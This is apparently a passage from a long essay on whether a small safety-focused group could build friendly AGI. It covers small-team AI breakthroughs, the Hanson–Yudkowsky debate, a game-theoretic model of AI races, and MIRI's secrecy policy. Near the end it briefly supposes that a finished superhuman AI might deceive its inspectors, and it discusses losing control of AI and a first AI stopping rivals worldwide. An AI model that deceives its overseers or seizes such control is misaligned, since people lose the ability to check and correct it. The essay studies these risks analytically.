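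*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by eight researchers at Google, introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. Researchers in Montreal had added attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on whichever words matter most for the one it is processing. The Google team kept attention and removed the step-by-step processing, so the new network could process all the words of a training text at once and make much better use of graphics processors.

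The larger of their two main models trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, which the Singularity Institute could have paid for. But they weren't working apart, because they could draw on Google's salaries, spare computers and experienced colleagues while they tried versions that didn't work. The team's small size shows only that a large company can let a few people pursue a good idea.

A more recent example is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published by herself in October 2025. It has about 7 million parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as a 70-billion-parameter language model. To solve a puzzle, the network takes the puzzle, its current answer and some working notes, improves the notes several times, and then improves the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times.

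Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model scored about 45 per cent on the first version and 8 per cent on the harder second version, better than many large language models at the time. When the organisers tested it on hidden puzzles, it scored about 40 and 6 per cent.

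The model can do very little else. It can't hold a conversation or write a program, and she trained separate versions for Sudoku and mazes. It also trained on many altered copies of the worked examples that came with the test puzzles. The model is good evidence that one person can find a method that gets far more out of a small network, as Byrnes would expect, but it is no evidence that the method extends to general intelligence. She was also working in industry, at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, and she started from another company's published model, which she simplified. Her training runs were cheap enough that a group could repeat them without outside capital.

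Johan Land did much better on the second version of ARC-AGI in January 2026, scoring 72.9 per cent at about $39 a puzzle with a system he had put together himself. His program sent each puzzle to commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5), had them try it in several ways, and then chose among their answers. He did not train a model. He needed no laboratory behind him, so unlike Jolicoeur-Martineau he was independent of employers and investors. But his system would stop working if those companies cut him off, and they had spent billions of dollars developing the abilities he was combining.

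All of these people could quickly find out whether an idea was any good, because somebody else had built a test that scored it. The Singularity Institute could prove that logical induction was correct, but it had no such test of whether it was getting closer to a Friendly AI. Soares wrote that outsiders would have to judge its progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. A small team's brilliant record of making AI more capable may therefore give little reason to expect the same success in making it safe.

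### Hanson and Yudkowsky after fifteen years

In 2023 a reader of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate graded each prediction that events had begun to test by asking which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Overall, the reader judged that Hanson had done slightly better, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

Yudkowsky won on Cyc, which he had dismissed and Hanson had defended, and got a little credit for expecting AI to arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. Hanson won on whether AI projects would converge on similar designs and so benefit from one another's improvements. He also won on hardware, because Yudkowsky had estimated that a human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one, whereas progress since 2012 had depended on enormous increases in compute.

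The grader found it much harder to say who was right about insights, the question that matters most for a small group. Yudkowsky had thought that human-level AI was about ten insights away, or possibly only one or two big ones. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. Altman has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many little changes, which supports Hanson's view. If Yudkowsky's claim was that a simple design would have very general abilities, language models support it.

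Hanson and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about how much of humanity's accumulated knowledge an AI would need. Hanson thought it would need a great deal. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it, and in 2017 he cited as evidence AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing against itself. The most general systems in 2023 were language models, which learn from a large part of everything people have written. The grader gave Hanson a slight edge if language models lead to AGI, and thought the edge might otherwise go to Yudkowsky.

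Commenters on the review disputed several of these grades. One argued that the transformer was a very simple idea and that GPT-4 was mostly that idea with more compute and a lot of engineering. Another thought that if researchers in 2008 had received the transformer paper but not modern chips, they would still have made rapid progress, because they would have known what to do with the hardware they had and would have bought more. Others doubted that AI systems share as much as the grader believed, since developers usually train each new model from scratch. Someone else said that if people still can't agree on who was right, the predictions may have been too vague to count.

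The later work of Gundlach and colleagues partly supports both sides. Most of the gains they estimated came from just two advances, which is close to what Yudkowsky expected. Hanson's critics can fairly say that a few people supplied the decisive ideas, but those ideas were decisive only with large computers and a vast amount of human writing, which other people provided.

### AI as extra staff

A small team can now get help from AI. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to port it, which means reworking it for a different language or system. Programmers have traditionally found big ports slow and tedious, but AI is well suited to them because the old version shows exactly what the new one has to do, and the same tests can check both. Sumner wasn't working independently by then,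 since Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research without such a clear target in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research projects with unpublished results, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both papers. The result was similar when the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

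Two projects are too few for a firm conclusion, and researchers may judge rival work on their own question harshly. But the result fits the study by Chen and colleagues, whose agents did very well at repairing faults in language models when they had test scores to aim for. Agents seem better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones are worth doing or what the results mean.

That could suit a group like the early Singularity Institute, which believed it had unusually good ideas but never had enough programmers. In 2018 it was still trying to recruit engineers who would move to Berkeley. A similar group today could rent AI agents by the hour to do much of that work, and test many more ideas with the same staff. But its larger rivals can rent or run far more agents, so this is unlikely to close the gap. It also wouldn't solve the group's hardest problem if nobody, human or AI,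 can tell which ideas about Friendly AI are right.

The group would also depend on the companies it was trying to do without. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had terms of service that forbid using their models to develop competing ones, and a group building its own superhuman AI would be a competitor. Open-weight agents would avoid that problem, but the group would still need computers to run them.

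## Racing, secrecy and trust

A group that refuses to run its AI until it has proved the AI safe gives everyone else more time to finish first. In 2013 Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala argued that teams willing to accept imperfect methods would therefore beat the Singularity Institute to AGI. They thought imperfect safety measures might do more good than a perfect theory that arrived too late.

Suppose the institute's approach has a 10 per cent chance of producing a fully safe AI. Its expected safety is then 0.10 × 1.00, or 10 per cent. A looser approach with a 40 per cent chance of producing an AI that is 40 per cent safe has an expected safety of 0.40 × 0.40, or 16 per cent, so on this calculation it is the better bet even though it will probably fail.

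The calculation assumes that "40 per cent safe" means a 40 per cent chance of a good outcome. If it instead means the AI has 40 per cent of the right values, Yudkowsky would have said the result might be worth nothing. The percentages are also invented, and if the looser AI were less than 25 per cent safe, the calculation would favour the institute's approach.

One reader expected that a team trying to understand the problem would get results sooner than teams trying whatever might work. Another answered that smarter rivals would work out what they could and fill the gaps with experiments. Nothing in the institute's later record suggests that it built faster than its rivals.

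Yudkowsky replied that a tiny risk becomes a large one if an AI takes it often enough. Suppose each time the AI rewrites itself, its goals have an independent chance *p* of going wrong. The chance of this happening at least once in *n* rewrites is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a billion, the chance is about 63 per cent after a billion rewrites and over 99 per cent after five billion. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent over a billion rewrites, the designers would need a *p* of about one in a hundred billion, and they could never run enough tests to confirm it.

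This calculation assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk, that failures are independent, and that nobody repairs the damage. If the AI got better at checking itself, so that each rewrite was half as risky as the one before, an initial risk of 1 per cent would add up to less than 2 per cent, however many rewrites followed. If all the danger comes from one flaw in the original design, a billion rewrites may be no riskier than one. Yudkowsky wanted a proof for a similar reason. A proof that covers every rewrite could still depend on a false assumption, but the designers would take that risk only once.

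The two arguments apply to different kinds of AI. If a seed AI rewrote itself a billion times, Fox and Sotala's 40 per cent could fall to almost nothing. Today's companies train a new model every few months and test it before release. Over twenty generations, an independent 1 per cent risk in each would give a total risk of 18 per cent. That is alarming, but imperfect methods would still have a good chance of working.

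### A model of the race

Fox and Sotala took it for granted that less careful teams would be faster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, asked how much safety each team would give up in order to win. Carl Shulman worked on the paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI. Their model has these parts:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
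- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams mind losing to each other. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

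Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to this position, because they knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Both teams choose the same *s*, so each has an even chance of winning.

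If one team lowers its *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so with *e* = 1 it gains 0.01 × *s*. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now 0.01 more likely to fail, so it loses 0.005 on average. At *s* = 0.8 the gain is 0.008, so the team does better by cutting corners. At *s* = 0.3 the gain is only 0.003, so it does better by being more careful. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = 0.5, where the winner's AI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

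Each team still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both had kept *s* at 1. Both have taken an enormous risk for no gain, but neither can do better by becoming more careful alone.

When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ reaches *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

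| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column. A team with many rivals will probably lose the race anyway, so it risks less by cutting corners. Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to cut corners.

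Suppose everyone knows that one team has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, and enmity is 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, its lead divided by the enmity, because if it were any more careful, the other team could profitably drop its own precautions and overtake it. Two teams that know they are almost level will take almost no precautions.

The figures in the table would be different if skill mattered more. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, adding a third team reduces the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat two rivals than one.

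### One more team or one fewer

A small organisation that joins the race and behaves like the other teams will usually make it more dangerous. With full enmity between teams and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. The organisation would presumably reply that it will behave differently.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model a team that refuses to compromise, but its chances can be calculated from their scoring rule. Suppose one of the two teams in the worked example keeps *s* at 1 while its rival stays at 0.5. The careful team wins only if its capability exceeds its rival's by more than 0.5, which happens one time in eight. Against two such rivals, it would win one time in 24.

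The careful team can do far more good if its rival believes that it will never cut corners. The rival then has less need to cut corners, and its best choice is to raise its *s* to about 0.82. The careful team wins a third of the time, and the total risk falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. If the rival doesn't believe the careful team and stays at 0.5, the risk falls only to 44 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from convincing others that the group is careful, which is difficult for a group that works in secret.

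A small team far behind the leaders does no harm if everyone knows how far behind it is, because how safely the leader works depends only on its lead over the second team. The small team becomes dangerous if it nearly catches up, since the leader then has to take more risks to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage mergers. Going from three teams to two undoes the increase from 50 to 67 per cent, and a joint project may also reduce enmity. This is a fairly strong argument for a capable safety group to join a leading company. But the merged team has to stay as careful as it is in the model, and DeepMind's founders had trouble holding Google to the safety terms they had agreed. A merger between two leaders would also do more good than a leader absorbing a group that was never going to win.

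The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that safety work always slows a team down, that each team makes only one choice, and that the first AI determines the whole outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that competition does not always make technology less safe, because legal liability, cooperation and the advantages of a reliable product can all change the result.

Experiments with people give the model some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired anonymous participants as rival companies for an average of ten rounds. In each round a player could develop technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had taken the most development steps by the end won. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. That is worrying for a small organisation, which will probably be behind for most of the race.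 However, people may be more careful when they are risking lives rather than the outcome of a game.

More recent theory casts doubt on the idea that ignorance is safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Equally advanced firms can agree to pause when they are only slightly ahead of safety research, but they race if they are too far ahead of it.

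Such a pause works better when each firm can see what the other is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises research in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. It also describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

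These results can be consistent. A team that has no way to cooperate becomes more reckless when it knows a rival is close behind, but teams trying to keep an agreement need to know that nobody is cheating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. So a small group may have a reason to hide its progress if it hopes to win by surprise, but it has a reason to share that progress if it hopes everyone will slow down.

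### The case for secrecy

A group that publishes everything it learns also helps people who don't care about safety. In 2018, MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results stayed inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the danger of publishing MIRI's discoveries. Interval arithmetic gives each number an upper and a lower limit, so that engineers know how large the error might be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, and he thought MIRI should publish discoveries like that as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it helped researchers invent the programs that can. A theory of how to direct an AI might similarly lead somebody to a more powerful AI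 years later, and nobody could tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make.

He conceded that the worry mattered less if AGI was very near, since nobody would have time to turn an abstract theory into a more powerful system. But people at MIRI disagreed about how long AGI would take, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

The institute was cautious even about results with no obvious practical use. Anna Salamon, by then on its board, said it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. The new policy let researchers share an idea with colleagues and worry about its dangers only if they wanted to publish it. Soares thought this would speed up their work considerably, because they had been avoiding whole areas of thought that might be risky.

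By September 2021 Yudkowsky wanted much of the field to keep its results private. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he described the time left before AGI as a shared resource that researchers use up by publishing. A researcher can keep a result quiet, announce it, explain it in a paper, release the code, or release the finished model. Each further disclosure brings more prestige and helps others catch up faster. He wanted companies to reward people who made discoveries and told nobody outside the company.

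He also argued that a project has to start keeping its work secret early. If it waits until the last few months, when everyone can see that its system will become an AGI, it will already have published nearly everything a rival needs. The rival might then finish three months later, and others would follow. Even if the first three groups were careful, he expected the fourth to make its AI powerful enough to kill everyone.

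Yudkowsky said he had a few ideas he could test only in a sizeable closed project full of trustworthy people, and that no such project seemed to exist. He would have considered working with five people at Anthropic whose project was separate from the rest of the company, or with a similar group inside DeepMind. Someone in the discussion thought five trustworthy people should not be hard to find and that money would solve the shortage of computers. Yudkowsky had once expected a private charity to build Friendly AI but was now looking for a small independent team within a large company.

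A small organisation can keep a secret more easily than a large one. Yudkowsky doubted that 150 employees could all know an important idea without someone mentioning it to a friend. He also worried about system administrators who could copy the code, and wanted each person to know only what their work required. But a small charity may have fewer people to guard its computers, and a foreign intelligence service can put far more effort into stealing a system than the charity can into protecting it.

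### What secrecy costs

Soares expected MIRI's policy to have substantial drawbacks. Collaborators outside the institute could not build on results they had not seen, and might waste time rediscovering them. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work was worth supporting. He thought MIRI could accept these drawbacks in 2018 because money was less scarce than before. A new group without a reputation would find it much harder to ask donors for millions of dollars while showing them nothing.

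A secret group also loses criticism from people who do not share its assumptions. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the institute planned to prove its AI's goals would never change but had published no details. He still tried to criticise the plan, using Gödel's theorem that any consistent mathematical system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Following an argument by the physicist Roger Penrose, he suggested that an AI based on such a system would be less capable than people. Penrose's argument is widely disputed, but outsiders could not check whether Hibbard's objection applied without a published plan.

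The danger is greater when a mistake could be fatal. If outsiders find an error in published mathematics, the author just has to correct a paper, but a secret group that makes the same error in the proof that its AI is safe may find out only after switching the AI on. The group could employ its own critics, but it would have chosen them, and people who doubted the whole approach might not have joined.

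Secrecy may also hide a small AI project from the public and its representatives while its most dangerous rivals read its files. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of the US Congress but not from Soviet spies. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that secrecy makes it more likely that people will lose control of an AI, and more likely that a few of them will gain too much power through it.

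According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race is likely to encourage secrecy, which makes proper public debate about the risks harder. This can happen even when nobody sets out to be secretive. Governments afraid of falling behind may also accept dangers they would otherwise reject.

### Why anyone should accept the result

If a small group announced that it had built a friendly superhuman AI, the announcement would be almost no evidence that it had, because a reckless or dishonest group would say the same thing. Many AI researchers have claimed to hold a secret that could lead to AGI, and outsiders have usually been right to ignore them. Private assurances from investors, like those that preceded Safe Superintelligence's unreleased model, are only slightly better evidence.

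The group could let independent experts inspect its work without publishing it, much as some companies have promised to do with embedded evaluators. This is probably the best compromise between secrecy and openness. The inspectors would have to be able to report bad news, and they would need to start long before the launch, because a finished superhuman AI might deceive them. They would also need to understand the system. If the method were truly new, perhaps only its inventors would understand it, and they might have to spend years teaching it to the inspectors, at the risk that one of them would use it elsewhere.

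Even a correct proof could show only that the AI would keep its goals, not that those goals were good. The institute proposed a theory of collective volition so that its programmers would not simply impose their own values on everyone. The AI would try to predict what humanity as a whole would come to want, and use the result to guide its actions. Hibbard doubted that such a prediction would produce a single answer, since people's wishes might develop in many different ways. He also asked what would stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method if the AI found no answer and therefore held back.

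The theory was a serious attempt to be fair, but its designers would still have decided how to predict people's wishes and what to do when those wishes conflicted. People who disliked these decisions could not have voted against them, and even those who approved would have had to trust that the programmers had built what they described.

A private group might answer that nobody else has permission to decide for humanity either. Voters in one country cannot authorise their government to risk the lives of everyone abroad, and shareholders have even less right to authorise a company to do so. If a careless rival is about to launch an AI, waiting for everyone's consent could be the most dangerous choice. This is a good reply to a critic who would trust any government over any charity, but a much less convincing reason for letting the group alone judge whether its AI is safe.

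*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If several groups decide separately, the most optimistic one will launch first. Suppose five groups have the same unsafe design, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one will launch it is 41 per cent, by the formula Yudkowsky used for rewrites. Requiring a second group to agree would reduce that danger, but it could also delay a safe AI.

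The group would need trust even more after it succeeded. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that a handful of careful projects could not stop somebody else from building an unfriendly AI three months to two years later. The first AI would have to be powerful enough to prevent this, and he thought an AI that powerful would be too hard to make safe in time. If a group succeeded, its AI would stop companies and governments around the world from doing something they believed they had a right to do.

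Hibbard predicted in 2005 that if the institute built a true AI first, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, received the same kind of threat. Hibbard added that the government had since largely given up trying to suppress research on codes. But a superhuman AI would matter far more to the government than an encryption device, and a small charity would have no means of refusing a takeover.
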